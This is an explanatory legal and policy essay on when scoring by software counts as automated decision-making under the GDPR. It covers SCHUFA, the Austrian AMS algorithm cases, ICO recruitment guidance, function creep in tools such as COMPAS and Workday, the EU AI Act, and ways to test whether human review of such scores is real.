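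The AMS planned to give the most support to the middle group. People with low prospects could still get 90–95% of AMS support measures, but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. An adviser would discuss the result with the jobseeker and make the final decision about their group.

The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from the start of 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned it from that date unless the AMS could find a legal basis for it by then. The authority accepted that advisers formally had the final say, but argued that their consultations had become so short that they might routinely adopt the computer's value. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It relied on the AMS's guidelines and training, and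 treated the possibility that advisers would ignore them as separate from whether the system was lawful.

The authority appealed to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), which waited for the CJEU's ruling in SCHUFA and overturned the lower court's decision two weeks later. The court reasoned that an adviser's final say could not by itself keep AMAS outside Article 22, because the lender in SCHUFA had also had the final say, and separating the calculation from the decision might be a pure formality.

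The judges then pointed out, as the lower court had not, that AMAS could be decisive even if training and guidelines showed that advisers did not rely on it exclusively. An adviser could listen to each jobseeker for half an hour, consider their debts and housing, and still assign them to the group AMAS had chosen nearly every time. To find out whether that was likely, the lower court would have to establish what else advisers took into account, how much it counted and how they were supposed to use the AMAS result. It had made no findings on this, so the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for a hearing.

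The Austrian judges extended SCHUFA, in which the CJEU had worried about a gap between two organisations, by applying the same test to a score that a single organisation calculates for its own staff. If other courts follow them, an employer that runs its own scoring software could be making an automated decision when it produces the score, even if its managers do some work afterwards.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, this time after examining the advisers' role in more detail. PPC Land reports that the advisers always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their prospects, could see an explanation of the computer's classification and could ask a colleague to check whether it was plausible. They were allowed to correct the value, and the system could not later overwrite their correction. The AMS also monitored how often advisers made changes,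 so it could step in if they routinely accepted the computer's result. The court concluded that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

Nearly all of this describes how the AMS arranged the work. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court found no indication that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite their instructions. PPC Land's account of the 30-page judgment mentions the monitoring but gives no figure for how often advisers changed a value in the pilot, which began in late 2018. That figure would have been more informative than the training materials, though a low one could also mean that advisers agreed with the system.

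In the Amsterdam court, the lack of proof that reviewers did real work counted against Uber, while in the Vienna court, the lack of proof that advisers would rubber-stamp results helped the AMS. The difference is partly understandable, because Uber had already deactivated drivers and could have produced its files, while the AMS had never used its system nationwide. But an organisation with good documents and no record of what its reviewers do would probably do better in the Vienna court.

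The AMS won the case too late to use the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said it had deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million, and would not revive it. A summary by the EU agency Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), says the decision supports the tool's "continued use", but the tool no longer existed. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

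### A lender that refuses 95 low scorers in every 100

The two approaches can lead to different answers, as in this example with invented figures. A bank buys scores from a credit reference agency. A loan officer spends twenty minutes on each application, reading the bank statements, checking the applicant's income and phoning if something is unclear. She is free to lend to anyone, and she refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores.

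Under SCHUFA, the agency has probably made an automated decision by producing the low score, because such a score leads to refusal in almost all cases, as the 95 refusals show. A court following the Amsterdam approach would start with the officer's twenty minutes of review. Her review is plainly more than symbolic, so the court would treat the bank's refusals as human decisions, even though 95 of them agree with the score.

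Both conclusions could be right, because one concerns the agency's actions and the other the bank's. In that case, an applicant could demand that the agency explain her score, but the bank would not owe her the safeguards for automated decisions.

The refusal rate alone also doesn't show how much the officer relied on the score. Many low scorers have missed payments or have little money to spare, so an officer who never saw the score might refuse most of them anyway. Suppose an equally careful second officer reviews the same 100 people without seeing their scores. If he refuses 92, the score seems to have made little difference. If he refuses only 40, the score probably explains most of the first officer's refusals. The CJEU did not have to separate these possibilities, because the Wiesbaden court had already stated in its question that the lender drew strongly on the score.

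A bank's refusal can also be automated when the agency's score does not count as a decision. Another bank's software combines the same score with income, savings and time in the current job. The software refuses 40 of every 100 low scorers, and a clerk approves all its results without opening an application. The agency's score probably does not play a determining role here, so producing it would not count as a decision. The bank's refusals are clearly automated, because nobody reviewed them.

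The Austrian litigation combines the two approaches. The Supreme Administrative Court framed the question as whether the score was decisive, and the lower court answered by examining what advisers could do. That works if advisers who have real influence also use it to reach different results. The careful officer is a difficult case because she has ample influence but agrees with the score 95 times out of 100.

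*When is a decision automated?*, an article in the German Law Journal, argues that existing legal categories suit systems that replace a person better than they suit the many systems that assist one. It proposes classifying such systems in more detail to identify which rights and laws apply. The more detailed categories would describe the officer's work more accurately than "automated" or "human", but a court hearing her applicant's case would still have to decide whether Article 22 applied.

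### What the Austrian courts require since SCHUFA

Austria has since produced several rulings on how far SCHUFA extends, most recently a Supreme Administrative Court judgment of 11 June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). In that case, a man asked a credit agency in 2021 for the data it held about him and complained when it did not give him all the information he wanted. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. It could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if their scores were too low.

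The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its scoring. The lower court dismissed the agency's appeal, finding it enough that the agency's business customers treated its scores as a decisive factor in dealing with consumers. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because nobody had established that the mail-order company had made a particular decision about this man, or how it had affected him. The court did not accept that the mere possibility of someone having used the score against him was enough, an argument it had already rejected in December 2025.

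This narrows SCHUFA. An agency still makes an automated decision if a lender relies strongly on its score to refuse someone, but a court has to identify the refusal. The requirement is reasonable, since a score that nobody uses has not harmed anyone. But it is awkward for the person concerned, who may be asking for information to find out whether the score has harmed them. The man may still win if the lower court finds that the mail-order company refused him a payment method because of his score.

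In its report on 2025, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) describes an order requiring a scoring company to explain which personal data it uses, how it calculates the score, what each piece of data contributes and how the result might affect future contracts. The order was not yet final, and it may be harder to defend on appeal if the authority did not identify a particular contract that the score had affected.

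Some complainants name both the credit agency and the company that used its score, so that they don't have to guess which one made the decision. This is a sensible precaution for someone who cannot see how the company used the score. In August 2024 a person represented by the privacy organisation noyb complained about both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier, alleging a breach of Article 22 among other things. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) dealt with both companies in one decision.

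### Does the ruling cover too much?

According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA had argued that scoring is not decision-making because any harm comes from the independent decision of whoever uses the score. The argument has some force, because an agency may sell the same score to a bank that refuses every low scorer and to a shop that only asks them for a deposit. The agency would then be making an automated decision when it supplied the bank but perhaps not when it supplied the shop, even though the calculation was the same. It may also have no way of knowing how either customer uses the score.

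The rule could also extend well beyond credit. Employers, landlords and insurers buy scores, background checks and risk ratings, and most of these products would be worthless if they did not influence decisions. The credit agency in the 2026 case complained about this breadth, asking whether the right to an explanation had to relate to a particular automated decision, or whether it was enough that the agency might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to one.

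The objection is weaker now than it was in 2023 because the Austrian court required the score to be tied to a particular decision. The score has to influence that decision strongly, and being useful is not enough. No court has defined how much influence is too much, which makes it hard for an agency to plan around the threshold.

The CJEU replied to SCHUFA that otherwise nobody in the chain might be accountable for the decision. OQ's experience supports this, since SCHUFA referred her to the lender and withheld the explanation. But this is a better reason to require an explanation of the score than to prohibit the scoring. Lawmakers could have addressed the problem by requiring agencies to explain influential scores, whoever makes the decision. The judges did not have that option under Article 22, because the prohibition and the additional right to an explanation both apply only when there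 is an automated decision.

For recruitment software, much depends on who controls the data. SCHUFA ran its scoring for its own purposes and sold the results. When a supplier scores applicants only on an employer's instructions, data protection law generally holds the employer responsible for both the scoring and the rejection, so a candidate has one organisation to ask. A supplier that keeps its own profiles of candidates and sells ratings to many employers looks much more like SCHUFA.

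### What SCHUFA means in the UK

SCHUFA does not bind UK courts. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, they need not follow CJEU decisions made after the end of 2020, though they may take them into account. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the UK law firm Bristows, describes the ruling as extending Article 22 to providers that generate a score, but the ruling concerns the EU's version of the article. The UK has since replaced its own version with Article 22A, under which the issue is whether a person was meaningfully involved in taking the decision.

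The new wording does not rule out the CJEU's approach. If a UK court accepted that producing a score was a decision, it would find no human involvement in that decision. The ICO's draft guidance leaves some room for this, because its definition of "decision" includes an outcome that may influence what happens next, and a credit score could be such an outcome.

In practice, the ICO has concentrated on the organisations that use scores. It audited developers of recruitment tools, but it looked for automated decisions about candidates among employers. A UK credit agency or recruitment supplier therefore has less reason than a German one to think that its score is already an automated decision, although the question remains open until a court rules on it. Such a company must still meet ordinary requirements of data protection law, such as accuracy and fairness.

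The ICO's approach could be another way to close the gap that worried the CJEU. The ICO expects reviewers to understand a system's logic and limitations and to consider the factors behind its output. A bank that could not explain a score it had bought would struggle to show that its loan officer met this standard, so it would have a reason to demand an explanation from the agency before signing the contract. If the agency refused and the bank used the score anyway, a UK applicant in OQ's position might succeed against the bank, but she would still not know how the agency had calculated her score.

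## How added functions turn a support tool into a decision-maker

An employer that questions its supplier before signing a contract learns what the tool does at the time. Two years later, the same product may also score candidates, hide some of them and send rejection emails, and staff may be using it in ways the supplier never intended. The employer can then be carrying out automated decision-making under a contract and a risk assessment written for a tool that did much less.

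### Feature creep, function creep and improvement

Software developers call it "feature creep" when a product gains so many functions that it becomes hard to use. When a tool is used in decisions about people, the bigger problem is that its role can widen after an organisation has approved it. The ICO describes the results of this in its recruitment use cases but does not call it feature creep.

Scholars of law and technology more often write about function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of task, and imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same. It is contestable because people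 could reasonably object if they noticed. Koops observes that most authors never define the term and assume readers know it has something to do with a system growing beyond its original purpose.

A tool can have feature creep without function creep. An interview scheduler that starts sending calendar reminders has gained a feature but is still a scheduler. If it starts scoring the people it schedules, its function has changed. An ordinary improvement, such as misreading fewer scanned CVs, makes a tool better at the same job. But an improvement can also lead to a change of function, because a company may decide that a more accurate tool no longer needs human checks.

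An essay published by the AI Now Institute argues that people are wrong to treat function creep as an exception, because the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. This is convincing for recruitment software sold by subscription, where customers pay partly for new functions, so an employer should expect a tool it has approved to change. But the employer still has to identify which changes need a fresh decision, and Koops's definition is more useful for that.

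### How a tool takes on more of the decision

An update can give a tool a new output. The ICO's draft guidance says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely, in most cases, to have a legal or similarly significant effect, so it falls outside the rules on automated decision-making. Suppose a company uses such a tool to summarise job interviews. One update adds a list of each candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the next adds a rating out of five. The rating is plainly profiling. The list probably is too, since the software has to evaluate the candidate to write it, but this is easier to miss because the list still looks like a summary.

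Staff can also start using an existing output in a new way without any change to the software. For example, a manager who used fit scores to decide which CVs to read first might start using them to decide which to read at all, and HR might later write a minimum score of 60 into the procedure. The ICO warned in 2024 that employers might use scores this way, and its later talks with employers suggested that they were doing so.

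A tool needs to be more accurate when it makes decisions than when it only supports them. One developer in the ICO's audits launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on it being "at least better than random". The tool gave only indicative grades in very limited areas, the developer's training made this clear, and recruiters corrected grades they thought were wrong. The ICO added that "better than random" would usually not be enough if an AI made recruitment decisions without human intervention. An employer that used those grades as a cut-off would be rejecting people using a tool that nobody had tested for that purpose.

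Sometimes an employer uses the same tool, with the same output, on different people or for decisions with higher stakes. Employers told the ICO that they had bought tools for particular kinds of recruitment, and some were considering expanding their use of AI. A personality test meant for school-leavers with short CVs may add little for a nurse with thirty years of references. If the employer later uses the scores to choose staff for redundancy, someone with a low score can lose a job they already have.

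A company may also give a tool more power because it seems to have done well. Suppose managers check 5,000 proposed rejections in one year and change 100 of them. HR sees that they agreed with the software 98% of the time and drops the check. If the managers were really reading the applications, next year's 5,000 rejections will include about 100 people whom a manager would have kept in. If they had come to trust a usually correct system and were rubber-stamping its proposals, HR can learn almost nothing about the tool from the 98% figure. The company may plan to keep checking a sample. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance, recommends this for finding errors and bias but does not count it as human intervention.

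The supplier may change the tool for every customer at once. Most developers in the ICO's audits trained a single model centrally and deployed it to all recruiters in the same way. They tested changes to scoring before release, which should catch faulty updates, but they could not test whether each customer's managers would keep reading applications afterwards. One tool also learned from recruiters' corrections to its grades, so its grading could shift without a new release. Many employers and suppliers reviewed their contracts regularly, usually once a year. If an update switched on automatic archiving just after a review, the archiving could run for nearly twelve months before anyone compared it with the contract.

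### One CV tool through five versions

A hypothetical example shows these changes in a single product. Every spring, a housing association gets 600 applications for call-centre jobs, and its hiring manager invites 40 people to interview.

| Version | What the tool does | What the manager still decides | Legal classification | What the association should update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sorts applications by vacancy and date | Reads all 600 and decides each one | Human decisions, no profiling | Nothing, if the original documents are accurate |
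| 1.4 | Adds a fit score from 0 to 100 | Reads all 600 and treats the score as one input | Profiling, used as decision support | DPIA, privacy notice, instructions to the supplier |
| 2.0 | Lists the highest scores first | Reads the top 150 and rejects 450 unread | ADM for the 450 | DPIA, privacy notice, record of lawful basis, ADM safeguards |
| 2.3 | Hides the 380 people who score below 50 | Reads 150 of the 220 she can see and rejects everyone else in bulk | ADM for the same 450 | DPIA, managers' training and written procedure |
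| 3.0 | Emails a rejection to the hidden 380 | Reads the same 150 and rejects the other 70 visible candidates in bulk | ADM for the same 450 | DPIA, privacy notice, instructions to the supplier |

In version 2.0, 450 people lost their chance of a human decision, although the software only changed the order of a list. Only version 3.0 looks automated, because the software now writes to candidates by itself. If somebody complained about version 3.0 and the association made the manager send the emails herself, the system would return to version 2.3, and 450 applications would still go unread.

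Nobody could have determined the legal classification of version 2.0 from its release notes, because a neighbouring association with the same version and 60 applicants might never carry out automated decision-making.

Version 2.3 leaves the number of unread applicants unchanged but makes the mistake harder to correct. In version 2.0 the manager could scroll down if the top of the list disappointed her, but now she has to know that a filter exists and switch it off. A manager who joins the following year may believe that only 220 people applied.

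The duty to assess risk probably arises as early as version 1.4, before any ADM begins, so an association that waits until it thinks it has ADM will do the assessment too late. The ICO says an organisation must do a DPIA if it carries out systematic and extensive ADM "or other significant decisions based on profiling". A manager who reads every application but takes a software score into account each time could easily be making the second kind of decision.

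Version 1.4 should also have raised a question about the contract. The ICO expects an employer to give explicit written instructions to a supplier working on its behalf, covering, among other things, the data the supplier may use and the output the employer wants. A score that nobody asked for is a new output, so the supplier should not produce it without an instruction. But the ICO's auditors found that such instructions were often broad and covered only principles. An instruction to "help the client shortlist candidates" would arguably cover every version in the table.

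### COMPAS moves from case management to sentencing

COMPAS, made by the American company Northpointe, is the best-known tool to have moved into higher-stakes decisions. It scores how likely defendants and offenders are to reoffend, and its developers built it to help corrections staff manage cases, for instance by choosing treatment and levels of supervision. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections introduced it across the state in 2012. Officials soon began including its scores in the reports they prepare for judges before sentencing.

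One of those reports concerned Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors in La Crosse had linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

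Loomis argued that the judge had denied him due process by relying on the score. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how it had produced the score. The score also drew on data about groups rather than on him alone. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, accepting that the judge had reasons for it that were independent of the score. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry several warnings, including one that COMPAS had not been developed for sentencing.

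The court therefore recognised that the tool had moved beyond its original purpose and let the new use continue with a warning attached. Relying on a warning seems optimistic, because Loomis's own report had carried a similar one and the judge had still cited the score. A judge who has read "high risk" can't easily set it aside when choosing a sentence, whatever the report advises.

*Loomis* does not show that the score changed the sentence, but another Wisconsin case, reported in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), gives better evidence that a score can. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the lawyers had agreed to a plea deal of a year in the county jail. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, one of the tool's creators, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing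 and had wanted to stay away from the courts, but had gradually softened on the idea. The judge then reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without COMPAS.

Both judges heard from lawyers, had other information and gave reasons, so neither was rubber-stamping. COMPAS gained influence over prison sentences while a person still made every decision, so a rule limited to solely automated decisions would not have covered the change.

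### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

Removing one of a tool's outputs can also make it more decisive. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. At first it could recommend detention or release, but Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had removed the release recommendation the year before. Officers could still depart from the software's recommendation.

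The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained figures for ICE's New York office and used them in a lawsuit, *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020). Between 2013 and June 2017, the office released about 47% of the people it classed as low-risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%.

Most of that fall may have had little to do with the software. ICE had adopted a much stricter detention policy under a new administration, and officers might have detained nearly everyone with the old version too. The change was also not strictly feature creep, because the tool did less than before. But anyone who had assessed the 2013 version would have described a tool that could support either detention or release. By the end of 2017 that description was wrong, because an officer who wanted to release someone had to disagree with the tool every time.

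### What the Workday filings show

People often cite *Mobley v. Workday* as proof that recruitment software has started making decisions. Workday sells human resources software to large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued it in California in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He says one rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

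In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let parts of the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that, on the facts Mobley alleged, the software was taking part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and was not just applying the employers' criteria by rote. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed his age claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. Neither ruling decided whether Workday is right.

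A later ruling is more relevant to feature creep. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024, about a year after Mobley sued, and argued that HiredScore's AI features were a separate product that did not belong in the case. In July 2025 Judge Lin included applicants whom those features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had enabled the features.

An employer that chose Workday before the acquisition could later switch on AI features from a company that had played no part in the original purchase. This shows how Workday's product range grew, but none of these rulings describes an employer moving from ordinary applicant tracking to automated rejection. Mobley's case is about discrimination, and he could win it even if every employer had switched on the screening tools the day it signed the contract. The case is therefore not evidence that the tools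 gradually became decision-makers.

### Why nobody notices

Buying software usually triggers an assessment. Procurement staff ask for documents, a lawyer reads the contract, and the data protection officer may see a DPIA. Turning on another function in the settings menu a year later triggers none of these checks, even if that function affects candidates more than the original purchase did. The product still has the same name and place on the approved list.

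People also tend to compare a new version with the last one rather than with the version they approved. The housing association sees version 3.0 as version 2.3 with an added email. Had anyone compared it with version 1.0, they would have seen that a filing system had become a system that rejects 380 people a year. This is why Koops's "imperceptible" changes can happen even when the release notes list every change.

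The DPIA is supposed to provide the missing comparison, but it is often out of date. One developer of game-based assessments in the ICO's 2024 audits had not reviewed its DPIAs since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool. The ICO does not describe the changes, so it is unclear whether any of them moved the tool closer to making decisions. The DPIAs had also been poor from the start. Some questions were unfinished or marked "N/A", the risks listed were to the company and not to candidates, and staff did not fully know which protective measures they were supposed to have in place. Another developer had recorded its main design decisions in a DPIA but did not always follow them.

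Employers' DPIAs had similar problems. *DPIAs*, a chapter of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, reports that several were significantly outdated and contained inaccurate or vague information. Most concentrated on the supplier's tool and included little about which decisions the employer would apply it to, or whether its output would make those decisions or only support them. This omission is a bigger weakness than age, because if a DPIA never recorded what the manager was supposed to decide, a later reader can't compare that with what she decides now.

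In one of the ICO's case studies, an employer used a chatbot to interview candidates and made automated decisions about whom to invite to the next interview. On its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) form, the employer answered "unsure" to whether this was automated decision-making. It rated the remaining risk as very high but took no steps to reduce it and did not consult the ICO. In another case study, one member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved the DPIA, with no recorded input from anyone else. A lawyer working alone is unlikely to find out if managers have stopped opening the applications.

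Responsibility is also divided. The supplier knows what changed in the software, the system administrator knows which settings are on, and the hiring manager knows what she reads. The data protection officer may know none of this unless one of them mentions it, and none of them has an obvious reason to. The ICO suggests using a compliance tool that tracks changes to a DPIA and automatically prompts reviews. That would help with forgotten review dates, but software can't prompt a review when a manager gets into the habit of stopping at candidate 150.

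### What purpose limitation catches

The purpose limitation principle in data protection law seems well suited to this problem. It requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids it from later using the data in a way that is incompatible with them.

The rule works fairly well when data moves to a different activity. Most developers the ICO audited had reused candidates' data to train, test and maintain their tools, and several had used it to develop other products. They often could not show that these uses were compatible with the reason for collecting the data. An employer that used old recruitment scores to select people for redundancy would face the same question of compatibility.

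It works much less well when the activity stays the same but the software does more of it. The housing association used CVs to recruit call-centre staff from version 1.0 to version 3.0, so its stated purpose remained accurate even though the person who had done the recruiting was by then largely no longer involved.

Broad wording makes this worse, and it may become more common with AI agents. SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI*, a summary of the regulator's work on agents, lists the risk that organisations will define their purposes too broadly in order to leave room for open-ended tasks. techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI opportunities and considerations* calls this "purpose creep". If an employer tells candidates it uses an agent "to support recruitment", the agent could be doing anything from booking a meeting room to rejecting applicants.

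### What a DPIA review catches

The duty to review a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is better suited to feature creep. Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, an organisation must review its DPIA where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. The ICO told developers and employers that they must update their DPIAs as the AI develops and when the processing changes. A change in use can require a review even if the software stays the same, because the risk to low-scoring candidates rises when a manager stops reading their applications.

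But an organisation can only review a change it has noticed, and a manager who has slipped into relying on the score does not usually report it as a change in processing. In its draft guidance, the ICO explains that a DPIA can help an organisation work out whether the ADM rules are likely to apply to its "intended processing". That is useful before launch, but the ICO could add advice to the chapter on asking the question again after an update or a change in working habits.

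A tool's legal position can change even if its DPIA is not updated. The association's 450 rejections became ADM in version 2.0, although every document still described decision support. From then on, the association was unknowingly obliged to provide the safeguards required for ADM.

### What the EU AI Act catches

The EU's AI Act deals with changes to AI systems more directly, and it can also apply to a British company if its system's output is used in the EU. The Act gives most duties to the "provider", normally the supplier that develops the system, and fewer to the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. Systems intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates are generally high-risk. An exception for narrow procedural tasks might cover version 1.0 of the housing association's tool, but the exception does not apply to systems that profile people. Version 1.4 would therefore be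 high-risk once the Act's duties for such systems apply.

Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that is made after the system goes on the market or into service. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a modification.

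Under the words "foresee or plan", a supplier could include ranking, hiding and automatic rejection in its first assessment and release them one at a time over three years. None of the releases would be a substantial modification, as long as the supplier had assessed them properly at the start. That is reasonable for the supplier, which has done the work, but it doesn't help an employer that looked only at the functions available when it bought the tool.

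Article 25 covers changes made by someone other than the original provider. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if an employer changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a company has a general-purpose chatbot for drafting emails, and a recruiter starts pasting in CVs and asking for marks out of ten. The software hasn't changed, but the company may have become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to covering a change in use alone.

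The Act's rules on modification leave a gap, though, because they would treat a careful manager the same as one who reads only the top 150 applications. A CV-scoring tool is already high-risk when the supplier sells it to help recruiters evaluate candidates, so it can't become high-risk again if a manager later stops reading low-scoring applications. She hasn't substantially modified the system either, because that requires a change to the AI system and she has changed only her own habits.

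Deployers' duties under Article 26 may fill part of the gap. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The manager's habit puts the employer in breach if the instructions forbid rejecting candidates on the score alone, but the employer has more room to argue if they only describe the score as "indicative".

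The supplier's advertising can also matter, because the Act's definition of intended purpose covers promotional and sales materials as well as instructions. A supplier that calls its score "decision support" in the manual but promises in a brochure to "clear unsuitable applicants in seconds" has probably made rejection part of the intended purpose, and should have assessed the tool for that use from the start. The ICO has no equivalent definition to apply in the UK, but it has asked developers to review how they design and market their tools in light of how employers use the scores.

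## How to test whether human review is real

To find out whether human reviews catch mistakes, an employer usually has to run a test with known answers. Supplier brochures and most of the employer's own records can't show whether managers still read applications. A policy describes what managers should do, and a decision log records who clicked "reject". Some records can, however, prove that a review did not happen.

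### What ordinary records can prove

If a written policy forbids managers to overrule a score, their review cannot meet the ICO's criteria. A policy that allows overrides is not enough to show that the review is real, because reviewers may not use their authority in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes Australia's Robodebt scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but investigations found that many processed them without a proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

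Training records show only who attended, unless the course ended with a test of what reviewers know about the tool. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, suggests questions for such a test, including how often the algorithm makes mistakes and how its output changes when particular inputs change. A manager who can't answer them lacks the understanding that the ICO expects, but even one who answers perfectly may still reject the red candidates at a glance, as the trained manager in the ICO's case study did.

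Access logs are the best ordinary evidence that a review did not take place. If nobody opened a candidate's answers before the rejection, and an auditor has confirmed that the answers weren't visible elsewhere, such as in printouts or dashboard previews, then nobody considered them. An opened file is much weaker evidence that a review did take place, since the manager may have opened it without reading it. Some organisations already have the data. In its 2024 audits, the ICO found developers that automatically logged when users accessed, read, edited or deleted information but did not meaningfully review the logs. The auditors were concerned about unauthorised access, but similar logs would also show which files nobody opened.

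Time per case is also better at exposing a fake review than at confirming a real one. Nobody can weigh an application in two seconds, but a ten-minute review may include a phone call. Averages are worse because they can hide rushed decisions. A manager who spends 4 minutes 40 seconds on each of 20 applications and 5 seconds on each of the other 80 averages one minute. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says there is no ideal length for a review. It suggests taking reviewers through the process several times, with synthetic data if necessary, to estimate how long they typically need. An employer could then compare the time spent on each decision with that estimate and look for those that fall far below it.

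A recorded reason is good evidence of real review if it refers to something in the application that the tool's output left out, such as "Supervised a night shift for two years, though the tool found no management experience." "Not a good fit" is weak evidence because it could apply to anybody. An auditor can take twenty reasons and check whether each would still make sense for a different candidate. But a manager can look for a specific reason after making up her mind from the score, and software can now draft one for her. If the employer asks for reasons only when she disagrees with the tool, it will have none for the rejections it most needs to check.

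### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate is easy to collect, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends it as a starting point for further investigation. It can't be much more than that, because it depends on the quality of both the tool and the reviewer.

Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, and *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Errors that she corrects then make up *e·d* of all outputs. The other 1 − *e* of the outputs are correct, but she wrongly changes a share *f* of them, which adds (1 − *e*)·*f*. The override rate *R* is the total:

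R = e·d + (1 − e)·f

An employer normally sees only *R*. The table gives two invented cases in which it comes out almost the same.

| For 10,000 outputs | Rubber-stamping a poor tool | Carefully reviewing a good tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's error rate (e) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 5% | 80% |
| Share of correct outputs wrongly changed (f) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Errors the tool makes | 1,000 | 50 |
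| Errors the reviewer corrects | 50 | 40 |
| Correct outputs she changes | 9 | About 20 |
| Override rate (R) | 0.59% | 0.60% |
| Errors that remain | 950 | 10 |

The two reviewers' override rates differ by about one case in 10,000, but the first reviewer misses 950 errors and the second misses 10. A low override rate alone therefore doesn't show how well a reviewer catches errors.

A high override rate is no more reliable. Suppose a tool gets 1,000 of 10,000 outputs wrong. A perfect reviewer changes only those errors, so her override rate is 10%. A colleague who has heard that management wants more disagreement changes every tenth output without reading it. His rate is also 10%, but if his choices are effectively random, he corrects only about 100 of the errors and spoils about 900 correct results. This is a good reason not to set reviewers a minimum override rate. Frequent corrections can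 also mean that the tool is faulty. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that a system that often needs human intervention to work correctly is deficient, and that nobody should put it into use until they have dealt with the risks.

Figures from real organisations have the same ambiguity. VioGén is an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Assuming officers change very few correct assessments, the tool could be wrong 6% of the time, with officers catching 80% of its mistakes, or wrong 40% of the time, with officers catching 12%. The EDPS treats the 95% as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising independent judgement, and the figure can't support a stronger conclusion.

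Fear can also keep the override rate low. Polish job centres gave clerks a handbook explaining that the profiling system recorded every change. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites 2022 research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska in which a clerk recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles because "the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to the EDPS. The small number of changes therefore partly reflects how clerks expected their superiors to react.

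The rate at which a manager changes scores is more useful when the employer has something to compare it with. If she changed 4% of scores in January and 0.6% in April, while the tool, the vacancies and the applicants stayed much the same, she is probably checking less than she was.

### Planting thirty errors

An employer can tell the two reviewers in the table apart by planting known errors in their work. It could mix 30 fictional applications with plainly wrong scores into each reviewer's normal work. For example, one candidate might have the forklift licence that the job requires, but the tool's output marks him down for lacking it.

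At the rates in the table, the careful reviewer would catch about 24 of the 30 and the rubber-stamper one or two. Thirty cases should therefore be enough to tell them apart. The careful reviewer has about a 96% chance of catching between 20 and 28, and the rubber-stamper has less than a 2% chance of catching more than four. Thirty cases are too few for finer comparisons, though. If a reviewer catches 15, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two-thirds.

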